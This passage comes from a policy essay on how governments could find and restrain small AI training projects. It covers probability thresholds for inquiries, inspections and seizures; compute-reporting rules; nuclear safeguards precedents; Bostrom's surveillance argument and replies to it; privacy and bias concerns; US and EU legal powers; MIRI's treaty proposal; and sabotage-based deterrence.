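These figures are too high if the signs are related, as satellite images and power records partly are. If, among sites the test has flagged, the second sign is only four times as likely at illicit sites as at others, the chance that a site with both signs is illicit is 9% instead of 32%.

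At 2%, officials could reasonably write to all 205 owners and ask what their computers are for. Inspecting them all would mean about 40 wasted visits for each useful one. At 32%, two visits in three would still be to innocent people, but a court might allow the inspections. The US Supreme Court has refused to put a percentage on probable cause, the standard for a search warrant, but in *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003) it upheld the arrest of one of three men in a car where police had found cocaine that none of them claimed. Seizing equipment is much harder to justify at 32%, because six of the nine owners affected would have done nothing wrong.

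### Weighing delay against mistakes

An authority can act now or wait for better evidence. Waiting does little harm if the authority can still step in later, but it can do a great deal if the project is illicit and the opportunity closes in the meantime. Acting now is worthwhile if

chance the site is illicit × chance that delay closes the opportunity × harm averted > chance the site is innocent × cost of acting wrongly

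Suppose also that stopping an illicit project averts $20 million of harm. If the site is innocent, assume that an inquiry wastes $1,000 of people's time, an inspection costs $100,000 in lost work, legal fees and exposed secrets, and a seizure costs $2 million because the business fails. The table shows the minimum probability that the site is illicit for each step to be worthwhile.

| Step | Cost of acting wrongly | If delay has a 10% chance of closing the opportunity | If delay has a 50% chance |
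|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | $1,000 | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Inspection | $100,000 | 5% | 1% |
| Seizure | $2 million | 50% | 17% |

If there is a 10% chance of losing the opportunity to act, one sign justifies an inquiry, two justify an inspection and three justify a seizure. If the chance is 50%, one sign justifies an inspection and two justify a seizure. Officials can therefore justify acting on fewer signs by claiming urgency, which outsiders can't easily check. A court should ask them for evidence of urgency as well as guilt.

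The rule favours cheap, reversible steps because they need little evidence, and these steps also produce more evidence. Suppose that 90% of innocent owners can answer a letter convincingly, with invoices and a plausible account of their work, but only 30% of people running illicit projects can. The letters would then reduce the 205 flagged sites to about 23, of which three are illicit. Each remaining site would have a 14% chance of being illicit, which is enough to justify an inspection in this example.

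A letter can also warn a guilty project, which may then move or destroy its records. Before sending one, the authority may have to ask a seller or cloud provider to preserve its own records. If even that request could tip off the project, an inquiry is no longer a low-risk first step.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes a similar sequence for states that find ambiguous evidence against one another. They would first ask for clarification, then focus their checks on the suspicious facility or staff, and then use methods that the agreement would not normally allow. In an extreme case, they could demand that a state switch off its clusters while they investigate. Such a pause is relatively cheap for a small project. Leaving sixteen rented H100s idle for a week wastes about $13,000 at the $5 per GPU-hour assumed earlier, though a start-up that misses a deadline could lose far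 more.

The last step on that list is a partial penalty, meant to deter a state from committing many ambiguous violations. This kind of penalty suits states better than people. A government can impose a third of a trade sanction on another government, but a court should not give someone a third of a prison sentence because there is a one-in-three chance they are guilty.

### Rules for small amounts

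A reporting duty would apply to everybody but burden owners much less than a licence does. The owner of a small cluster would send the authority an address, the number of chips, a responsible person and a broad purpose, and could start work without waiting for approval. The duty would also make the remaining unregistered sites more suspicious. If 95% of innocent owners register and no illicit project does, an illicit site is 20 times likelier to be unregistered than an innocent one, which makes a missing registration exactly as strong as the second sign in the example. If only half of innocent owners register, an illicit site is just twice as likely to be unregistered, and a flagged site without a registration has a 5% chance of being illicit. Registration therefore needs to be easy, since every innocent owner who forgets makes the register less useful. Some illicit projects would register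 under a false purpose, which would make a missing registration weaker evidence.

Pistillo and colleagues describe several schemes in which duties increase with compute. A 2024 model bill from the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, would have required developers of lower-compute models to register beforehand and run benchmark tests. Developers of larger models would have had to submit a safety plan and get a permit. Pistillo and colleagues opposed low thresholds at the time, because smaller general-purpose models had not yet posed extreme risks and more than 200 models had already passed 10^23 FLOP.

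They also note that post-training can improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 30 would. A regulator can allow for this by setting the reporting threshold below the level of compute that worries it. If it is worried about models trained with 10^25 FLOP and allows for the full factor of 30, the threshold is about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, which sixteen H100s reach in twenty months.

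Thresholds for small amounts also need a rule for which holdings to count together. Under American securities law, investors who agree to act together count as a single holder and must disclose a combined stake of more than 5% in a company. A chip rule could likewise add up all the clusters whose use is directed by the same people, whoever bought them. Ownership alone would be a poor test, because a university may own forty small clusters that forty professors run separately, and a leasing company may own thousands of chips without deciding what any of them do.

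Rules based on chip counts will always cover many innocent people, so some rules use capability or purpose instead. Executive Order 14110, for example, set a lower compute threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Pistillo and colleagues warn that it is hard to verify how much biological data a developer used, or to decide how much should bring a model under the rule, and that the compute needed to train such models may become too small for any threshold to be practical. A rule could also apply once a model passes a test for a dangerous skill, but before release only its developer may know that it has passed. Evidence of purpose, such as a message about a planned attack, is far stronger than any chip count and justifies action even against someone with one laptop. Police already have powers to act on such evidence, but they need an informant or a record to find it.

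Finally, regulators have to keep compute thresholds up to date. In a survey of American federal agencies that Pistillo and colleagues cite, all the agencies said that periodic reviews had improved their rules at least some of the time, and agencies were more likely to hold reviews when the law set a clear interval. For AI, that interval should be short. If the compute needed for a capability falls threefold each year, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have to fall to about 4 × 10^23 after three years to cover the same capabilities. But a regulator that only lowers the threshold will eventually require hobbyists to register, so regulators should also raise or abolish it when models of that size prove harmless or defences improve.

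### How nuclear inspectors treat small quantities

The IAEA has dealt with a similar problem for half a century. It defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of nuclear material at which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Like the decision rule, the agency's inspection schedule accounts for delay. It depends on how quickly a state could turn the material into a weapon. The agency aims to detect a missing significant quantity within about a month if the material is ready to use, and within a year if it still needs enrichment.

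Full inspections make little sense in a country with a few grams of nuclear material in a hospital or university. From the 1970s, the IAEA offered such countries a small quantities protocol, which suspended most of the inspection rules. A country qualified if it had no nuclear facility and its holdings were below limits such as one kilogram of plutonium and ten tonnes of natural uranium.

Under the original protocol, a country did not have to send the IAEA an opening inventory, and inspectors normally had no right to check that it was below the limits. In September 2005, the IAEA's board decided that this was a weakness and revised the protocol. The new version is closed to any country that has or plans a nuclear facility. Countries that sign it must report what they hold, tell the agency as soon as they decide to build a facility, and accept inspections. The change applied to countries with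 the old version only if they agreed, and some held out for many years. Saudi Arabia kept the old protocol while it was building its first research reactor, and did not ask to give it up until 2024.

The 2005 reform is a good model for small AI projects. It exempts small holders from most of the routine work but still requires them to report, and it lets inspectors check whether they qualify for the exemption. An AI authority could similarly register small clusters and visit a random few.

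The comparison is much weaker for setting the threshold. A bomb needs a minimum mass of material, fixed by physics, but AI has no equivalent minimum. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that a slightly smaller cluster can usually do the same work in slightly more time, and that small differences in compute tend to make small differences in performance. Plutonium is also not a consumer product, whereas a low limit on compute would soon cover ordinary gaming cards.

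### When the feared harm is extreme

The decision rule gives sensible answers when the harm is $20 million, but not when it is human extinction. American regulators value a prevented death at roughly $10 million, so eight billion deaths come to $8 × 10^16. With a 10% chance that delay closes the opportunity, a $2 million seizure is worthwhile if the site has at least a one-in-four-billion chance of causing the catastrophe. An authority could justify seizing all 20,000 sites, since nobody could show that the chance at any of them is lower than that.

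Averaging expert opinion doesn't help. Suppose nine advisers put the chance at one in a trillion and the tenth says one in a million. The average is about one in ten million, which is four hundred times the level that justifies seizure, so the most alarmed adviser alone has decided the policy. Preparing for the worst case regardless of probability has the same problem, because somebody can always describe a worse case.

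The calculation also leaves out disasters that the authority might cause. *Democratising Risk*, a critique of research on human extinction, uses the term "response risk" for the danger that measures against a catastrophe do more harm than good. A government that can seize any computer on a one-in-four-billion suspicion could itself become a catastrophe, and nobody can estimate that probability either. The rule gives no answer when both sides of the inequality contain a huge harm with an unknown probability.

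Even when a fear is vague, a legislature could reasonably fund more inquiries, better tests and a register, because the stakes are high and these measures burden each innocent person very little. But it should require evidence about the particular site before allowing entry or seizure. This means accepting some risk that a more suspicious authority would have avoided.

### Bostrom's case for preventive policing

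*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, examines what would follow if that risk became intolerable. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but one could be black, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His main example is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Bostrom considers it luck that nuclear weapons turned out to need materials that are very hard to produce.

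Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, no global institution can reliably solve the gravest disputes, and people have a wide range of motives. Some people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. By devastation, he means that at least 15% of humanity dies or that world output falls by more than half for over a decade.

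Bostrom argues that ordinary deterrence would fail if mass destruction became easy. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would cause such destruction if they could, which would be over 8,000 people worldwide, and some of them would not care about being caught. States would have to watch everyone closely enough to intercept anybody who began to prepare an attack. He imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, and software that alerts human officers to suspicious behaviour. Such a system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output.

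He also argues that governments could not safely wait for the danger to appear, because a surveillance system would take years to build and they might get only hours or days of warning. He suggests a state could build the system in advance and leave it mostly unused. He concedes this raises the risk of tyranny, but thinks a careful system built in calm times might prevent a worse one built in a panic. The history of emergency laws gives some support for this view. Congress passed the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded American surveillance, 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

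Bostrom discusses the extreme measure of locking people up when unreliable signs suggest a more than 1% chance that they will try to destroy a city. He predicts that after the loss of a few cities, the public would probably accept jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. In the earlier example, a 1% standard would allow detention at all 205 flagged sites after a single test. There would be about 42 innocent sites for each illicit one, which is well within Bostrom's ratio.

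Bostrom describes these policies without recommending them. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a critical forum post, complains that people often misread him on this point. Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question. He says almost nothing about the drawbacks of surveillance because they are well known, and he doesn't judge whether the benefits outweigh them. He suggests that governments might start with narrower measures, such as tracking key biological equipment, checking laboratory staff and protecting whistleblowers.

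His argument would apply to small AI projects only if they could cause destruction on that scale and defences could not contain it. He also says that surveillance works only if an observer can tell the dangerous activity from behaviour that nobody wants to ban. That is difficult with early AI work, since even an officer who watched every keystroke might see only a person fine-tuning a model.

### Replies to Bostrom

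Some critics doubt that the danger is so great. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, another forum post, argues that few people want a global catastrophe and that continued technological development is not inevitable. On the first point, if each of the 20,000 sites in the example had five staff and one person in a million wanted mass destruction, the expected number of such people across all the sites would be 0.1. Most illicit projects would then belong to reckless or greedy people, whom ordinary penalties can deter. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), is also sceptical that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and warns against relying too much on governance.

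The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, accepts much of Bostrom's framework and proposes two additions. One is that researchers should map possible technologies in advance, so that governments know which are dangerous and can steer development away from them. He compares this to a mechanic knowing which parts of a car tend to fail, but a mechanic has seen thousands of similar cars break down, and nobody has such a record for methods that don't exist yet. A modest version is realistic for AI, because tests of open-weight models can show an authority which small projects deserve attention.

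His other concern is that repression creates some of the people who want to destroy civilisation. He names the effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who turns against humanity after Red Guards kill her father. She is fictional, and Ćirković doesn't measure how often this happens in reality. But because illicit projects are so rare, even a small effect would cancel out the benefit of surveillance. In the numerical example, the number of illicit sites would double if harsh treatment led one in every 4,000 innocent sites to become illicit.

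### Privacy, research and unequal suspicion

A register of small clusters would contain the names, addresses and research interests of thousands of people who had done nothing wrong. Thieves, foreign intelligence services and commercial rivals would all want it. Bostrom himself warns that people who think everything they do is on record may become more guarded and conventional. In research, that loss would be hard to see, because no one records how many students choose duller thesis topics to avoid a government form.

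Governments have also misjudged which research to suppress. Bostrom mentions that American agencies tried and failed to stop the publication and use of strong encryption developed in the 1970s and 1980s. Officials feared it would help criminals and enemies. It did help some of them, but it now also protects online banking and private messages for billions of people. Research on small, efficient AI models could be similar. It lowers the cost of a dangerous project, but it also lets a hospital run a model on its own computers without sending patients' records to a technology company.

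Suspicion would not fall equally on everyone. In 2018, the US Justice Department launched the China Initiative to combat economic espionage, and several of its cases against academics collapsed. The department ended the programme in 2022 after critics said it treated people of Chinese descent as suspects. Yu Xie and colleagues later surveyed about 1,300 American academics of Chinese descent, and 72% said they did not feel safe as researchers. The most worried people may have been more likely to respond, but a programme that frightened even half that share would seriously damage a country that depends on foreign scientists.

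Nationality is also weak evidence. Even if illicit sites were twice as likely as legitimate ones to be foreign-run, which is only an assumption, a foreign operator would raise the chance that a flagged site is illicit from 2% to about 5%. About 95% of those suspects would still be innocent, and officials would have singled them out partly for their nationality.

Researchers with little money can look suspicious because of how they work. They buy used chips, work from home, rent from cheap providers and have no lawyer to answer letters, and each of these could appear on a list of warning signs. Exemptions for accredited universities, like New York's, add to their disadvantage, because an independent researcher in Lagos or Manila has to explain the same machines that a professor is trusted to run.

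Political abuse may be the gravest danger, because it turns the system against the people who could otherwise correct it. From the 1950s to the early 1970s, the FBI used powers meant for suspected subversives to spy on and disrupt civil rights groups, including Martin Luther King's. A government that can demand an explanation from anyone with a few chips could demand one from an opposition newspaper that uses AI to search leaked documents. An inspection would expose the newspaper's sources even if the government lost the case.

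### Limits on the authority's powers

Researchers have proposed several safeguards. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, approve searches under an AI agreement. For declared organisations, he recommends automated checks that report only possible violations and bring in a human reviewer when needed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* would keep the output of routine technical tests as close as possible to a yes or no, and would require several parties to approve enforcement. It also advises against research on lie detectors, which Scher includes among his options, because governments could easily abuse them. Bostrom proposes "structured transparency", in which a surveillance system works only with permission from several independent bodies and reveals only what a particular decision requires.

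These measures would reduce abuse, but the people operating them might all answer to the same government. The last safeguard in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* is simpler and harder for an official to get around. It limits verification to projects that use thousands of chips, so most people never encounter the system. An authority that extends its checks to projects with sixteen chips gives up that protection and needs stronger rules to replace it.

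The authority should publish how many sites it flags, how many turn out to be innocent and how errors vary between groups. After a fixed period, it should delete the records of people it has cleared. Its more intrusive powers should expire unless the legislature renews them.

The authority should also have to compensate innocent owners in full. In the example, seizing all nine sites that show two signs would cost $12 million in compensation for six mistakes. The expected benefit of seizing them now instead of waiting would be about $6 million, so an authority that had to pay for its mistakes would have a good reason to inspect the sites first.

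## How can authorities stop a small project once they find it?

Most small AI projects are legal, so finding one usually gives an authority no power to stop it. In the United States, no general federal or state law forbids a private group from training a model on sixteen H100s or post-training one it has downloaded, and the group needs no permission. The EU's AI Act regulates models and systems once they are put on the market or into use, and exempts nearly all research and development before that point. If the people involved are not planning a crime and obtained their chips and data lawfully, authorities have no law to enforce against them.

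Officials can still talk to such a group. They have more options if the group has released a product, bought chips across a border or shown signs of planning a crime. The table lists the main responses, from mildest to most severe, under American and EU law as of December 2026.

| Response | Legal basis | Evidence needed | Speed | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact and advice | None needed | A reason for concern | Days | Yes |
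| Demand for information | EU AI Act, for models on the market; subpoena in a US investigation | Little about the particular firm | Weeks | Yes |
| Inspection | Consent or a warrant | Usually probable cause | Days | Mostly, but secrets stay exposed |
| Loss of cloud service | The provider's contract | Whatever the contract requires | Minutes | Yes |
| Refusal of chips | Export controls | Specific grounds for concern | Immediate to months | Yes, but slowly |
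| Court order to stop | A law the project is probably breaking | Likely breach and serious harm | Hours or days | Yes |
| Seizure | Warrant | Probable cause | Hours or days | Chips yes, lost business no |
| Prosecution | Criminal law | Proof beyond reasonable doubt | Months or years | Barely |
| Sanctions | Emergency powers, mainly over foreigners | An official finding, without a trial | A day once prepared | Slowly |
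| Disruption or force abroad | Security Council approval or self-defence, often disputed | No agreed standard | Hours to months | No |

### A visit or an offer of work

When evidence is weak, a conversation is a suitable response because it does very little harm to an innocent person. In 2015, officers from Britain's National Crime Agency visited about 50 addresses of people who had registered with a website that sold cyberattacks but did not seem to have launched any. An AI authority could similarly visit a group whose plans looked reckless, explain what the law forbids, and tell them whom to call if an experiment produces something alarming.

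Scher and colleagues want every member of their proposed agreement to have an agency that keeps in touch with researchers who work close to banned topics. They cite the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs, as a precedent for offering researchers something as well as warning them. A grant or a job could work well with a researcher who mainly wants to do interesting work, but the offer would only alert someone who wants to hurt people that they had been found.

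### The EU AI Office and models below 10^25 FLOP

European regulators have the broadest powers over small developers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand technical documents from providers of general-purpose models, run its own evaluations, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It can use these powers to enforce the duties on documentation, copyright and training data, which apply well below 10^25 FLOP. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The higher figure is the ceiling, so a firm with a turnover of €1 million could in theory be fined €15 million. But the fine has to be proportionate, and a group with no assets could not pay it.

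The office sent its first formal requests for information within weeks. They went to more than 30 companies because those companies had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the office, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. Some of the recipients presumably trained their models with less than 10^25 FLOP, since only about 30 models in the world were above that level in 2025 and the largest companies had mostly been talking to the office already. If a company's answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate the model itself.

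The Commission can also place a model below 10^25 FLOP under the heavier duties. Articles 51 and 52 of the act let it designate a general-purpose model as carrying systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria include the model's size, training data, test results and number of users. The developer of a designated model has the same duties as a frontier company. No American law gives a regulator a comparable way to respond to a small model that turns out to be dangerous.

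If an evaluation raises serious concerns, the Commission can take a model off the market. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

Most early-stage projects are nevertheless outside the office's reach, because they have put nothing on the market. Post-training creates another gap, because under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a group that modifies somebody else's model normally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For DeepSeek-V3, a third is 10^24 FLOP, which would take sixteen H100s five years.

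The office is also short of people. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which campaigns for stricter enforcement, wants regulators to concentrate on the few providers of the most capable models, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). That is sensible advice for a unit of 36. A small developer will probably hear from the evaluators only if somebody complains.

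### Who may enter the building

No American agency may enter an office merely because it contains AI chips. If the owner refuses, police need a warrant based on probable cause that they will find evidence of a crime. Congress could authorize routine inspections, but the owner would still have some protection. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors need a warrant when an employer refuses them entry, although they can get one by showing that they chose the site under a neutral plan. Inspectors could use the same kind of warrant for random visits to registered small clusters.

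To evaluate a model, the AI Office can ask for access to it over the internet or for its source code, but it does not inspect buildings. National authorities in the EU can visit businesses unannounced under product-safety law, but only to check products that those businesses sell.

The inspections in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues are meant for disputes between states. The host country would have to let inspectors into a suspected site within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. The treaty allows at most 20 inspections a year in any one country, so visiting the 205 flagged sites in the earlier example would take more than ten years. An earlier draft, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, let a majority of a fifteen-member council approve an inspection. The later draft requires consensus in a council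 that begins with only the United States and China, so either country could block an inspection on its own soil. For small projects, the treaty would therefore have to rely on each country's own police.

### Cutting off computing power

A cloud provider can suspend a customer within minutes if the contract bans harmful use, and can restore the account if the suspension was a mistake. But in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies into dropping a customer to punish the customer's speech, and American courts have not settled how far publishing a model counts as speech. A suspension may also delay the group only until it opens an account elsewhere.

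The customer's records may be more useful to authorities than suspending the account. Without a judge's approval, American investigators can require a provider to preserve the records for 90 days, and they can renew the requirement once. To read the records, they need a subpoena, a court order or a warrant, depending on which records they want.

Refusing chips works best against foreign buyers. BIS, the American export-control office, can turn down a licence application. It can also tell a supplier that sales to a particular buyer now need a licence, and that requirement takes effect at once. BIS can add an organisation to the Entity List if specific facts give it reasonable cause to believe that the organisation poses a significant risk to national security or foreign policy, a much lower standard than a conviction requires. A majority of the committee that runs the list can add a name,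 but removing one takes a unanimous vote, so a mistake can last for years.

A separate American rule requires a licence for exports of any size if the seller knows the buyer will use them to make chemical or biological weapons. A seller in the United States may refuse a domestic customer, but BIS has no general power to order a refusal, and refusing doesn't affect chips the group already has.

### Court orders, seizure and prosecution

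A judge can halt a project within hours by issuing a temporary restraining order. Under American federal rules, an order issued without hearing the other side lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it once for the same period. But the judge must find that the project is probably breaking a law, and the state AI laws don't cover small projects because they exclude anything below 10^26 operations.

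Authorities can sometimes use consumer law to stop a small project. In 2021, the photo-storage company Everalbum agreed to delete facial recognition models it had trained on its users' pictures, after the Federal Trade Commission accused it of misleading those users. The case did not depend on how much compute Everalbum had used, so regulators could seek the same order against a two-person start-up, though not against one that had used public data honestly.

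Police need a warrant to seize computers, which requires probable cause that the machines were used in a crime or hold evidence of one. A judge can approve a warrant the same day, and sixteen H100s in two servers would fit in a van. The owner can ask the court to return the computers, but a start-up may fail while it waits.

American law has no general offence of building a dangerous model. It does have several offences that apply at any scale:

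- Attempting or conspiring to develop a biological weapon carries up to life imprisonment. Prosecutors could charge people who were post-training a model for that purpose before they had made any pathogen, provided that messages or witnesses proved what it was for.
- Federal hacking law also covers attempts and conspiracies, so a group that builds a tool for a planned attack does not have to carry it out.
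- Wilful breaches of export law carry up to 20 years in prison, which is why smugglers of even a few chips can face serious charges.
- Anyone who knowingly gives money, equipment or expert help to a designated foreign terrorist organisation commits a crime. Since February 2025, the list has included several Latin American drug cartels.

All four depend on what people know or intend, so a prosecutor has no case if the only evidence is that a suspect had a downloaded model and two servers, with nothing to show their purpose.

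Authorities can impose sanctions without a trial. An American president can declare an emergency and freeze the assets of foreigners, and banks, chip sellers and cloud companies usually drop a sanctioned customer immediately. Sanctions would have little effect on a group with few assets and no need for foreign suppliers. The law that allows this doesn't let a president freeze the property of Americans whose project has no foreign connection.

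### Resolution 1540 and projects abroad

Police cannot raid an office in another country without that country's consent. They can ask for help under a legal assistance treaty, but this often takes months, and many countries will search a building only for conduct that is also a crime under their own law. Such a request would probably fail in a country where small-scale AI development is legal.

Governments once had a similar problem with weapons, because the main treaties restrained states and some countries had no adequate law against private trade in weapons technology. In April 2004, a few months after Abdul Qadeer Khan's nuclear network became public, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540. It requires every member state to pass and enforce laws that stop private groups from developing, acquiring or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control exports of related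 materials. The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, so the duty binds even states that signed none of the treaties.

The resolution does not authorise anybody to use force, and some states enforce it much better than others. It already covers a group that uses AI to develop a biological weapon, because the weapon is forbidden whatever tools the group uses, but it does not cover a group that trains a general model.

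A version of Resolution 1540 for AI would have to define what private groups may not do. This was fairly easy for weapons because hardly any private group has a lawful reason to build them. But thousands of firms have lawful reasons to post-train a model, so the resolution would need a test based on capability or purpose that nearly two hundred legal systems could apply. It would also need the consent of the United States and China, which both have vetoes and large AI industries.

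### The Proliferation Security Initiative and the *BBC China*

In December 2002, Spanish marines boarded a ship called the *So San* in the Arabian Sea and found North Korean Scud missiles under sacks of cement. The missiles were going to Yemen, which had bought them legally. The United States decided it had no authority to keep them and let the ship go.

President George W. Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative the following May. Its participants, now more than a hundred states, promise to stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction, missiles and related goods. The initiative has no treaty, secretariat or powers of its own. A state searches ships in its own ports and waters, or asks a ship's country of registration for permission to board. The United States has sped up this permission through agreements with 11 countries that register many ships. Under its agreement with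 Liberia, it may board a ship if Liberia does not answer within two hours of acknowledging the request.

The best-known interception of the period came that October. American and British intelligence learned that the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship, was carrying centrifuge parts that Khan's network had made in Malaysia and sent through Dubai. German officials asked the owner to divert the ship to Taranto in Italy, where inspectors removed five containers. Libya, which was already in secret talks with Britain and the United States, announced in December that it would give up its weapons programmes. Officials have disagreed about whether the operation belonged to the initiative and how much the seizure influenced Libya. The inspectors in Taranto also missed a container, which reached Libya. Libya reported it to international inspectors in March 2004.

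Authorities could stop a crate of chips on its way to a sanctioned buyer if an informant had identified the crate, but the operation would lack most of the other advantages that made the *BBC China* operation work. Centrifuge parts have few other uses, while a server with eight H100s looks like every other server of its type. Libya could not make the parts itself or rent them, but an AI group whose chips don't arrive may be able to rent some. A model can also be sent over the internet instead of by ship. DeepSeek-V3's weights take up about 700 gigabytes, which a one-gigabit connection can carry in an hour and a half. The usual outcome would probably be closer to that of the *So San*, since officials who opened the crate would often find goods that the buyer was entitled to have.

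### MIRI's plan for states outside its agreement

Scher and colleagues would create the missing law by treaty. Each member country would ban restricted research at home and punish people who did it. The ban would also apply to work divided among countries. In their example, a company in one country employs somebody in a second to operate chips in a third, and all three governments would have to stop their part of the work.

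In a separate post, MIRI describes a mix of pressure and rewards for states that did not join. Members would refuse to sell them AI chips or chip-making equipment and could ban imports of their AI services. People and firms from member states could not fund, host, teach or equip banned research anywhere, and a researcher who moved abroad to continue it would risk arrest. States that joined would get access to supervised computing power and help with costs. MIRI expects non-members' chips to wear out gradually and thinks better algorithms could make up for the shortage only after many years of research.

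If these measures fail, the draft treaty allows "Protective Actions", which range from cyberattacks to seizing or destroying hardware. Except in emergencies, members should first try trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. Any member with credible evidence could act without the council's prior approval against "a State or other actor", which includes private groups. The member would have to announce its purpose and the conditions under which it would stop. The council would review the action afterwards, and other members would promise not to retaliate.

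The earlier draft presumes that any unauthorised AI development beyond the treaty's training limits aims at superintelligence. Sixteen H100s reach the lowest of those limits in eighteen days, so a start-up that failed to report a run could fall under the presumption. The treaty requires measures to be necessary and proportionate, which ought to protect the start-up from anything more severe than a police visit. But a government that wants to strike a foreign site could still use the presumption to argue for the strike, and it shouldn't be able to.

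The legal basis for force is also weaker than the draft implies. The draft relies on the right to self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to cases where "an armed attack occurs", and many governments reject preventive strikes. The treaty's members agree that such a strike is not aggression, but their agreement would not bind a state outside the treaty.

MIRI's main precedents are North Korea and Iran. Scher and colleagues concede that severe sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons. Sabotage and air strikes slowed Iran's programme. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged centrifuges around 2010, and Israel and then the United States bombed nuclear sites in June 2025. But Iran had a few large, fixed plants and a government with much to lose. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a small effort, such as work on a new kind of AI, might need only a few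 researchers and ordinary hardware.

The commenter who raised drug cartels with MIRI expected a ban to leave many useless chips for cartels to pick up and a surprising number of AI researchers willing to work for them. The only remedy the commenter could suggest was to recognise cartels as something like states so that they could join the agreement. MIRI replied that the chips would not be useless, because their owners could still run existing models on them and sell that service legally. It compared keeping researchers away from cartels to existing work against terrorist recruitment.

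The reply is right about the market for chips, but the post it refers the commenter to, on states outside the agreement, deals almost entirely with governments. A government can lose trade, visas and access to computing power. A cartel already operates illegally and under sanctions, so most of the steps on MIRI's ladder would add little to the threats it faces. The useful measures against a cartel are those police already have, such as informants, arrests and pressure on suppliers. A cartel would have other assets that are harder to protect than a project with a few servers.

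### Would a threat of sabotage deter small groups?

A harsher way to restrain AI projects abroad is to threaten sabotage. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang argued that great powers would make this threat to stop a rival from building a superintelligence. They called the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a similar arrangement in which states escalate from cyberattacks and corrupting models to destroying data centres or chip factories.

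Critics doubt that this would work even between great powers. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) says the United States might see China stockpile chips for an ordinary cloud service and attack by mistake, or might miss a new algorithm. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that the threat can restrain governments only if they already believe in it. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that sabotage only delays a developer, who can resume from the last good copy of the model. It adds that even Stuxnet probably damaged only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached.

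Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) also assessed the plan in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. One of their objections is that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having it sabotaged, so it may as well carry on.

Replying to these critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that sabotage would be useful even if it only slowed a rival, because a state that kept going would have to spend heavily on protection and would reveal its intentions. They also argue that the danger of war comes from the race to superintelligence, whether or not anyone adopts their plan. Their argument is reasonable for two governments that watch each other constantly.

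Deterrence by threat of sabotage doesn't carry over to low-resource actors. Hendrycks and Khoja say that states can sabotage frontier projects because these need billions of dollars of hardware in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. A project with sixteen chips doesn't need such data centres. MIRI's conditions for deterrence include that the deterrer can monitor the forbidden step, that the threatened harm exceeds the expected gain, and that the other side takes that harm into account. Nobody can monitor what a small unknown group does with two servers, and the group may not know that anyone has threatened it.

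A small project also has little to lose. Suppose a criminal group has a 5% chance of being discovered each year and would then lose sixteen H100s worth $500,000. Its expected loss is $25,000 a year, which wouldn't deter people who hope to make a million dollars from fraud. The prospect of prison is a much stronger deterrent, especially for engineers with families and other job offers, but it does little to deter somebody who expects to die in an attack.

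A small group is easier to stop than a state once somebody finds it, because a raid may take everything the group owns, while a state can rebuild a data centre that burns down. If a cooperative police force can reach the group, sabotage has no advantage over arrest. If not, a military strike would still be hard to justify, since one Tomahawk cruise missile costs about $2 million, four times as much as the chips, and civilians may work next door.

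### Acting before the whole network is known

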